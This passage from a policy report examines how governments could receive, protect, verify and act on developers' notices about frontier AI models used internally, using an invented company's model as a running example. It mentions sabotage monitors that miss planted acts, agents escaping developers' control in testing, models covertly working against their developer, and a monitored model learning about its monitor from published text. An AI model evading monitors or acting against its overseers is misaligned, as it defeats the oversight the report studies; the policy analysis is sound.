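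The line about the internet barrier shows that nobody has tested the barrier against the stronger model. An official should raise this the same day. The notice gives a date for the missing biology test, so the official knows when to follow up.

The usable notice is also much more dangerous if the wrong people read it. A rival would learn how Northmoor uses its best model, and a malicious employee would learn that the monitor misses almost one act of sabotage in five.

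### Choosing the readers

| Version | Who could act on it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator only | One agency | Outsiders can't tell whether the agency did anything |
| Shared among agencies | Testers, cyber defenders and health officials too | More copies to steal, and more offices that might exploit them |
| Redacted public | Researchers, customers and legislators too | Companies may remove too much |
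| Full public | Everyone, including attackers | Weaknesses become known before the company can fix them |

After developers objected, California's legislators dropped the plan to publish SB 53's reports on internal use. The enacted law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

The objections to publication have some merit. Charnock and colleagues point out that a published report could reveal a new training run long before the model's release, and that news of a sudden shift of computing towards internal research could make rivals hurry. Publication could also give companies another reason not to look for problems.

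Outsiders can find faults that a company's staff have missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He had the company's cooperation, so the example supports giving details to trusted experts more than publishing them. Public reports also give people a record to check a company's later claims against, and they put pressure on companies with weaker practices. But they may also let a company use a competitor's low standards to excuse its own.

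Both papers recommend a detailed private report and a shorter public one. Charnock and colleagues would let developers decide, for now, what goes in each. That is a weakness, because a company will be tempted to hide embarrassing information along with dangerous information. The law should decide instead. A civilian regulator would receive the full notice, and only the regulator would see the annex on insiders. The testing body and the agencies that defend against hacking or disease would receive the parts they need, and the public would get a few facts specified by law.

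### Trade secrets and public records

Much of what a company wants to keep secret soon becomes less sensitive. Kestrel 4 stops being a secret when Northmoor starts selling it, and the weakness in its monitor matters much less once the company has fixed it. A law could therefore set a date when each item's confidentiality expires and let the company apply for an extension. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest giving regulators information about a model's family first and publishing it after a short delay. They would also let companies report computing in a normalised form, which hides the raw totals.

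The federal Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but an agency generally has to release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. California's exemption is broader. It removes entire summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public records law, so even harmless sentences can be withheld. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause does not mention the summaries, so an official who reads something worrying in a summary may hesitate to share it.

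Who makes the redactions also matters. Under SB 53, developers redact the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's rule on trade secrets, which Charnock and colleagues cite as a precedent for redaction, a company can mark what it considers secret, but the agency makes the final decision. The FDA rule is a better model for AI notices, provided the agency receiving them has someone who can judge whether a claimed secret is real.

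### Protecting the store of notices

A spy who stole every developer's notices could compare the companies and choose the easiest target. Hackers have already breached government systems that hold sensitive business filings. In 2016, hackers took companies' unpublished results from the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Traders made more than $4 million by trading on them, according to charges the commission brought in 2019. In January 2024, an intruder got into the CISA system that held security plans for chemical plants, though the agency found no evidence that the intruder took any data.

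Developers have had breaches too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts how a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and how unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. It estimates that frontier companies can generally stop criminal gangs but not the best-equipped states. Those states may therefore already be able to steal much of this information from the companies, but the agency would hold all of it in one place.

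The simplest way to protect sensitive information is to collect less of it. A notice doesn't need model weights, source code, working attacks or prompts that defeat a safeguard. Officials who need to see these can inspect them at the company. For example, Northmoor could report in its notice that its monitor caught fewer than 90% of planted acts, and show officials the exact results in person. Delaney and colleagues add a newer concern, that a misbehaving AI model might read what a company publishes about its controls. A public description of a monitor could end up in the training data of the model being monitored.

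### When allies want the same information

Sharing is harder when the agencies belong to different governments. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners got the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

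How much access Britain lost is unclear. The institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, and The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the institute as explaining that Anthropic had given the model to no organisation outside the United States. But the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The British government responded to the Politico report by stressing that it works closely with Washington and arguing that no country could tackle these risks alone.

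On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A day later Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that when Bloomberg asked him whether the arrangement would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

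The American position had some logic. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software is a weapon even in an ally's hands, and a government will want to repair its own networks first. But British and American hospitals use much of the same software, and British testers might find a danger that the Americans had missed. The United States may also have had motives other than security. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) described frontier models as a new way for the United States to influence its allies.

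The dispute was about access to models, and sharing a notice reveals much less than giving access. American officials could send the Kestrel 4 hacking result to London the day it arrived without handing over anything that could be used to attack a network. The law or an agreement between governments should include the right to share such results, because the UK institute's voluntary arrangements gave it no way to insist. Britain could also require its own notices from companies that do business there, but a developer with conflicting instructions would probably obey its home government.

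### What the public loses

In August 2026 the White House told companies that it would not publish its new framework for evaluating advanced models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only companies in the voluntary process would see the details. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that other companies would stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

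*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER bill, wants a civilian agency to oversee AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". A Semafor columnist was less worried because he thought the government did not yet have much of a method to hide, though he agreed that secret tests do not inspire confidence and that nobody approves drugs or cars that way. If he was right, publishing the framework would have let outside experts help improve it.

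Secrecy about notices would have more practical costs. A hospital that doesn't know about a jump in hacking ability has no reason to bring forward its software updates. Scientists can't point out that a test was badly designed, and voters can't tell whether an agency ignored a warning. A short public register would meet many of these needs. The entry for Kestrel 4 might read:

> Northmoor began internal use of a new model on 3 March and notified the regulator on 6 March. In early tests the model was better than the company's public models at attacking computer networks. It can change the company's training code. Outside testers do not yet have access.

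The regulator could publish the entry 30 days after receiving the notice. An entry would alert thieves to the model, so the regulator should be able to delay publication if it gives a legislative committee its reasons in writing. In this example, anyone could work out that officials learned of the model 3 days after internal use began and the public learned of it after 33 days.

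## Checking that notices are true and complete

Northmoor, the invented company with the new model Kestrel 4, might send its regulator a false notice, for instance by reporting that its monitor caught 41 of 50 planted acts of sabotage when it caught 30. Or it might send no notice at all. Missing notices are much harder to find than false ones, because an official who has received nothing may not know there is anything to look for, while one who doubts a notice at least knows which model and claim to check.

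| Check | Can it reveal a missing notice? | Can it reveal a false one? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of developers | Only by showing officials whom to ask | No |
| Records from cloud and chip suppliers | Yes, for a very large training run | Only false dates or compute figures |
| Power use and satellite images | Sometimes, for a large new data centre | Only gross errors about size |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if they know what the company has filed | Yes |
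| Outside audits | Only if the auditor looks for unreported models | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if they have wide enough access | Yes |

### Whom to ask, and about what

Regulators normally decide first whether the law covers an activity, then demand information about it, judge whether the company has complied and enforce the law. Kwon and Casper argue that this order does not work for models that stay inside a company. Whether the law covers such a model depends on how much compute went into it, what it can do and how staff use it. This favours the developer, because only the developer has those facts and officials cannot make it hand them over until they have established that the law applies.

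The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have this problem. The bill covers companies that develop advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce, which arguably includes a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations purely to automate its own research. That company would have to take part in the bill's testing programme, but the Department of Energy can't require this of a company it doesn't know about. Since the bill's ban on deployment does not cover in-house models, Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break this law for years, until an employee spoke out or the model went on sale.

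The fines in the bill, which has not left its Senate committee, would not change that. They could reach at least $1 million a day, according to Modern Action's guide to the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. If the company stayed silent for three years, it would owe about $1.1 billion at that rate, but the department would collect none of it unless it learned of the model.

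The circularity matters most for obscure companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say publicly that they train very large models, so an official could already write to each of them. But the official would have difficulty knowing which models to ask about, and a company would probably contest a demand for everything about every model it has ever trained.

New York's registration rule solves part of the problem by giving the state a list of developers, though not of their internal models. Developers have to renew their registration only every two years. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold between filings. A company willing to hide a model may also be willing to skip registration, although few companies able to train a frontier model could stay unknown for long. California has no registration requirement.

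Legislators could make registration more useful by requiring each registered company to sign a quarterly list of every model it uses internally. Officials could demand the list without first proving that any particular model exists. A company that left out a model would then have made a false statement, which is easier to prove than a failure to volunteer information. It would also have difficulty claiming that it left out a model by mistake if half of its engineers used it.

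### What chips and electricity reveal

A model is easier to hide than the machines that train it. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips, which the developer usually buys from one company and often rents from another. Those suppliers have their own records, which do not depend on the developer's honesty.

A draft of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required operators of large computing clusters to adopt written procedures for customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. Operators would have had to assess, among other things, whether a customer meant to deploy such a model. The governor vetoed the bill.

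Officials could use suppliers' records to check a developer's account of how it used its chips. The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips from the earlier examples provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the developer reports 120 million for training, 60 million for serving customers and 10 million for tests, 26 million are unexplained. Since 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, that is enough for a secret run of 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold. The gap could also come from broken chips, failed runs and small experiments. The check is much better at finding the very largest runs. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP on this cluster, the account would have to be accurate to about 3%, but it could be wrong by almost a third and still rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP.

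A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud provider to report on it. The chipmaker knows how many chips it sold and to whom, but the buyer may since have leased them to someone else. A developer can also spread its work over several cloud providers, each of which sees only its own share, so an agency would need to combine their records.

Electricity is even harder to hide. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster needs 140 megawatts. The operator has to sign a contract with a power company and install transformers and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Officials can therefore learn that somebody is building a large data centre, often long before it opens. But they can't tell from the meter whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Training tends to make thousands of chips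 pause and restart together, so a detailed power record might give a hint, but an operator can smooth out these swings in power use.

Compute records give officials a good reason to ask about a large run, but none of this evidence shows what a model can do. Two runs of equal size can look the same from outside even if one produces a mediocre chatbot and the other an expert hacker, because the difference comes from the data and the training methods. The evidence is also nearly useless for detecting internal use. A thousand employees who each use ten million tokens a day need about 8 × 10^21 operations a day, which the cluster can perform in under four minutes. Small training runs are hard to detect too, since the cluster could train the small distilled model from the earlier example in less than a day.

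### Employees who speak up

Staff who use an unreported model are the people most likely to know about it. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 protects employees who report their company to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it endangers the public or has violated SB 53. Developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates on what they have done about a report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, adds that in a retaliation case a court can shift the burden of proof to the employer and make it pay the employee's legal fees.

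The protection covers few people, however. Kwon and Casper note that it applies to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer who uses an unreported model to write code every day. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis, although developers use outside firms for some of their most dangerous tests. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

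When notices are filed confidentially, a Northmoor engineer who knows that Kestrel 4 exists has no way of knowing whether the company has told the state about it. A public register would let her check. If a register revealed too much, the law could instead require companies to show their staff the date and subject of each notice.

Staff may also be afraid to speak up. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what a spokesperson described as violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the dismissals give other employees a reason to be cautious.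 An anonymous channel offers only limited protection, because when 40 people know about a model, the company can often guess who reported it.

### Outside audits

An auditor can compare what a company says with the records behind it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did this for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey that Anthropic cited was weak evidence because of its sample size, wording and the difficulty of getting well-judged answers to such questions. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR also found the redactions in the public version justified on balance.

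Checking claims about a model's behaviour is harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to generalise from test results beyond the settings in which researchers obtained them. Suppose an auditor repeats Northmoor's sabotage test and the monitor catches only 30 of 50 planted acts. That would not prove Northmoor's figure of 41 was false, since the auditor might have planted harder cases. The auditor would need the original transcripts to find out.

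Auditors sometimes cannot run the tests themselves. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious attack method they had verified.

An auditor who checks only the notices a company has filed will never find a missing one. Financial auditors face the same difficulty with hidden debts, so they look through a company's later payments for bills that should have been in its accounts. An auditor of an AI company could start with records the company keeps for its own purposes, such as computing bills and lists of who can log in to which model, and look for a notice to match each model. If Northmoor's logs showed 300 engineers using a model called Kestrel 5, the auditor would ask to see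 the notice for that model.

The law does not yet require much of this. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and letting government bodies verify their claims, but concludes that California must strengthen its system for assessing them. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification mechanism in either California's law or New York's. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. The California Assembly explained that this date would give the young auditing industry time to grow. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. Congress, licensed private bodies would assess the safety frameworks, governance and risk monitoring of very large developers.

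The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page that commits them to steps including internal controls, a team to oversee those controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force. They are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

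A company can meet the December deadline before its auditor has checked anything. The published milestones also don't require the auditor to tell officials about unreported models. Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to verify compliance. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as promising that officials were not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies' assurances, but the task force has not yet said how officials would check those assurances.

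### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with continuing access to its models and records. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give them "employee-like access". The two companies have since taken rather different approaches.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools much like those of its own risk assessors. METR can publish without approval, although Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can also say publicly what kind of material the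 company removed and whether it agrees with the removal. No other evaluator has this much freedom at Anthropic. Evaluators on the lowest of its three tiers, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need permission to publish.

Anthropic previously named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it.

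OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models covertly work against the company. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with voluntarily choosing credible partners. But he points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, and that Transluce cannot publish its results on internal-only models.

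The assessors also have limited contact with staff. None can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Apollo can publish what it learns from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was walking back. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

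These differences affect how likely evaluators are to discover that a notice is missing. A METR researcher with an ordinary Anthropic login might spot a model that no regulator has heard of, while an assessor who sees only the models that OpenAI has selected probably would not. But neither company has announced that its evaluators will check what it tells the authorities. A notification law could have evaluators confirm the company's quarterly list of models directly to the regulator, and bar the company from ending their access for reporting an omission.

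Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have reason to avoid criticizing it. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. METR explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, because it relies on good relationships with companies, it had let participants withdraw quietly, challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes held back an unflattering claim.

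There are also very few evaluators. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is right about a full audit, but a few people with good access can still find specific faults. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found, in three weeks, several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

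### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Kwon and Casper use a stricter example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose on-site inspectors can see monitoring data in real time. These inspectors can catch both false notices and missing ones, because they can read the instruments themselves and don't need a notice to learn that a reactor is running.

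A nuclear inspector has several advantages that an AI inspector would lack. A nuclear plant needs a licence, so the commission already has a complete list of sites. A reactor also stays where its owner built it. A developer can copy a model's weights to a rented data centre in another state within hours, and an inspector at its headquarters might see nothing unusual. Engineers know what temperature and pressure a reactor can safely reach, but nobody has a comparable measure of a model's willingness to deceive its developer. An AI inspector would therefore need access to records of where models run and who uses them far more than a desk at the developer's headquarters.

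The nuclear inspector also works for the government, and the plant's owner can't send her away. Today's embedded evaluators are at AI developers by invitation, and the developers can ask them to leave. Legislators could give evaluators the same standing as the inspector, but they would still have to work around how easily software can be copied.

### What a developer risks by staying silent

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty covers missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and failures to follow the company's own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that were reasonable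 in the circumstances and made in good faith.

A company that is tempted to hide a model can compare the benefit with the expected fine:

expected fine = p × F

Here p is the chance that somebody detects the violation and F is the fine. If p is 10% and F is the maximum of $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000. A developer with revenue of $47 billion a year takes in about $89,000 a minute, enough to cover the maximum fine in about 11 minutes and the expected fine in just over one minute.

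Better checks would raise p. Suppose whistleblowers have a 10% chance of exposing a hidden model, auditors 30% and suppliers' records 5%. If the checks work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.95), or about 40%. The table uses both detection rates.

| Penalty | Fine | Expected fine at 10% | Expected fine at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | $400,000 |
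| SB 53 before legislators cut the maximum | $10 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Risk Evaluation Act, for a model hidden for a year | $365 million | $36.5 million | $146 million |
| 1% of annual revenue | $470 million | $47 million | $188 million |

The detection rates are invented, but they show that even quadrupling the chance of detection makes little difference when the maximum fine is so low. Kwon and Casper suggest fines scaled to revenue, as in the last row, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what an internal system can do. Executives would find it harder to treat personal liability as a business expense.

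A small fine is enough when a company gains nothing by staying silent. This would be true of most notices, because they cost little to send and do not delay the work. The exception is a notice that would bring in testers just before an important launch, which is also the kind officials most need to receive. If Northmoor expected the testers' attention to cost it $50 million in lost sales, and had a 10% chance of being caught, only a fine above $500 million would deter it from staying silent.

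Companies have other reasons to submit true and complete notices. Several developers depend on large investors and corporate customers, who may not forgive them for concealing a danger. Reputation is a weaker deterrent when notices are confidential, though, because the public may never learn that one was missing. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the industry. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that OpenAI made commitments to state attorneys general about its safety decisions when it restructured, which might give those officials another way to act.

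On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's emergency office had considered too minor to require a report under SB 53. He alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He seeks penalties of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but he has also asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

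The suit may also discourage developers from recording problems. Bonta cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported those cases itself. Yet in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also complains that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the true extent of its violations. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that writing down less is safer. Legislators can reduce that danger by setting a much lower penalty when a company promptly reports a violation than when someone else uncovers the same violation.

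## Acting on a notice in time

Suppose Northmoor's notice about Kestrel 4 is true, complete and on time. The regulator now knows that 340 engineers are using a model that sometimes breaks into simulated corporate networks, but they are still using it. Someone at the agency has to read the notice, get access to the model, test it and decide what to do, and the agency needs the legal power to carry out its decision.

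### A six-week budget

A developer plans to release a model in six weeks and notifies an agency today. Testers need four weeks with the model. Officials need two more to weigh the results, consult other agencies and decide whether to object. In days, that leaves:

42 − 28 − 14 = 0

With no days to spare, any delay comes out of the time for the decision. The table adds three ordinary problems, one after another.

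| What goes wrong | Total days lost | Days left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 14 |
| The company takes a week to set up access | 7 | 7 |
| A broken scoring program also costs the testers a week | 14 | 0 |
| The company also moves the release forward a week to beat a rival | 21 | −7 |

In the last row, the model goes on sale a week before the testers finish. A law could save a week by requiring the company to have the testers' access ready when it sends the notice.

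The model also keeps changing. Developers often adjust safeguards until launch, which is one reason outside testers may never see the final versions. It is probably best to test the model's capabilities first and its safeguards last.

Queues are a bigger problem. A team that spends four weeks on each model can test 13 a year. If ten developers each send 12 notices a year, an agency would need ten teams to test every model, or three to test a quarter of them. Notices may also arrive together, because companies time their launches to compete. If three arrive in the same week, an agency with one team would start testing the third model after eight weeks, two weeks after its planned release.

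Officials who are running late before a release have some leverage because the public doesn't have the model yet and the company wants to launch it. Officials can ask for a little more time.

### Without a release date

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. If the company had notified an agency that day and testers had started at once, they would have finished on 24 March and officials would have decided by 7 April, the day of the public announcement. Those six weeks would have protected the public before a release, but staff would have been using the model inside the company the whole time. If the company had taken five days to send its notice, the decision would have come on 12 April.

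The decision is also harder. Before a release, officials ask a company to hold back something its customers have never had. Six weeks into internal use, they would be asking it to switch off a tool its engineers rely on, and the company can estimate what the interruption would cost. Officials would therefore want stronger evidence before acting, and stronger evidence takes longer to collect.

Internal models also have no launch date to force a decision about testing. An agency with two models launching next month and one that may never be released will test the two launches first. The internal model could wait a year, even though it may be the most capable of the three. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the agency to reply to every notice by a set deadline, even if only to say that it will not test the model.

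An agency could recover the lost time by starting work before internal use begins. If a training run takes 58 days and the developer gives notice at the start, the agency can examine checkpoints in the last month of the run without delaying the developer. The results would be provisional, since post-training can change a model a good deal, but they would show which models needed a closer look.

Another way is to limit what the model may do during the six weeks. For example, staff could use it to write code that a person reviews, but it could not change training code or production systems by itself until the agency had replied. The company would keep part of the benefit, and the model could do less damage while testers examined it.

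The Hugging Face breach shows how little time an official would have to act, even with an early warning. OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. An official who heard of them the same day would have had just enough time for four weeks of testing and two weeks of deliberation. Even then, the testers might not have thought to run hundreds of agents together, and tests on a single agent could easily have missed the behaviour that mattered.

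### How other laws make companies wait

Some laws combine a notice with a waiting period, during which the company may not go ahead. This arrangement is stricter than notification alone but can be looser than approval, depending on what happens if the agency does nothing.

| | Wait after notice | If the agency stays silent | How the agency can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trials | 30 days | The trial may begin | Impose a clinical hold |
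| New chemicals in the US | 90 days | The company must keep waiting | Restrict or ban the chemical, or require tests |
| Large US mergers | 30 days for most deals | The companies may merge | Demand more information, or sue to block the deal |

Before testing a drug in people, a company files its plans and its laboratory and animal results with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may start the trial 30 days later unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, which it can also do after the trial has begun. The FDA can work this quickly partly because it reviews the company's experiments rather than repeating them. An AI agency could keep to a similar schedule if it relied on the developer's test results, but if it ran four weeks of its own tests, it would have only two of the 30 days left to decide.

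The rule for chemicals comes from the Toxic Substances Control Act. Until 2016, a company could start production if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not act within 90 days. Congress then required the agency to decide on every new chemical. The EPA can extend the review by up to 90 days. If it is still late, it must refund the company's fee, but the company has to keep waiting. The agency has often missed its deadlines, so a shortage of reviewers now delays harmless chemicals as well as dangerous ones.

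Under the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. If either agency makes a "second request" for information, the companies generally cannot complete the deal until 30 days after they supply it. The agencies make second requests for only a few percent of deals, and they must go to court to block a merger. Most companies are therefore delayed by a month at most, and the agencies spend their time on the few deals that worry them.

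The merger rule is probably the best template for regulating internal use of AI. Suppose developers had to wait two weeks before using each new model, and the agency could add six weeks for the 10% it wanted to test. The average delay would be about 18 days (14 + 0.1 × 42). With 120 notices a year, the agency would fully test 12 models, which is nearly a year's work for one team.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a longer period for the use he considers most dangerous, developing a model's successors. His outline for legislation, published on 30 November 2026, includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model this way, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try 14 days, counted from the end of training.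 Sixty days would more than cover the six-week budget. Fourteen days would be too short even for the testing, although the company could use them for its own checks.

Amodei's wait would apply only to AI research, so staff could still use the model for other work on the first day. A law would also have to cover versions of the model that exist before training ends, because staff may already be using them, as Anthropic's staff were with Mythos Preview.

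Having to wait also burdens a developer far more than having to give notice. At the current pace, the time horizon of the best models grows by about 40% in 60 days, so a company that waited alone could quickly fall behind. Amodei wants the rule to bind every American developer, with tighter export controls to preserve the country's lead over China while they wait. The greater burden also gives companies a stronger reason to describe early use as testing, and it makes false alarms more harmful. A wait should therefore have a narrower trigger than a notice.

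### What the agencies can do now

California could receive 40 summaries a year if ten large developers each filed every quarter. The state's single AI science adviser could read them all, at a little under one a week, but could not also spend a month testing a model, and nobody would read them while the adviser was on holiday. SB 53 also does not let the state order a developer to halt a model. The attorney general can sue over a violation, but that is slow, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has complied with the law.

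The European Commission has had much stronger powers since August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability on the market or have the provider withdraw it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $47 billion, 3% is about $1.4 billion.

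These powers work best on products. Withdrawing a model from the European market would not affect a model that only the developer's American staff use. An order to reduce the risk could help, but the developer would probably first dispute whether the Act applied. The Commission must also consult a board of member states before it tests a model. It may test only if documents have not settled whether the provider complies, or if it is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. It could therefore need weeks before it could start a four-week test.

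CAISI, the American testing centre, already tests unreleased models, but only when developers agree, and it cannot stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposal for reviews before release, points out that even a compulsory review would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If a review lapses at a deadline and the agency is short of testers, a company can wait for the deadline to pass.

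As a rough estimate, if CAISI spent half of its $10 million on testers who cost $400,000 a year each, it could employ 12, or two teams of six, and test about 26 models a year. With $100 million, it could have 20 teams and test about 260. The staffing figures are invented, but Congress has considered the larger budget. Under a June 2026 draft bill, summarized in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, CAISI could have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, charged fees to large developers, and paid technical experts more than the standard federal scale allows. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money, some of which would have gone to licensing private testers.

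Supporters of compulsory testing disagree about who should do it. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers both CAISI and licensed private bodies, known as independent verification organisations, strong options. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece, prefers private bodies, arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet. That is a good reason for several groups to develop tests, but it doesn't explain why the government should not run them once they exist. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

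### The federal review of 2026

The Trump administration controlled two releases in June 2026 despite lacking legal authority. The president's order of 2 June declined to authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

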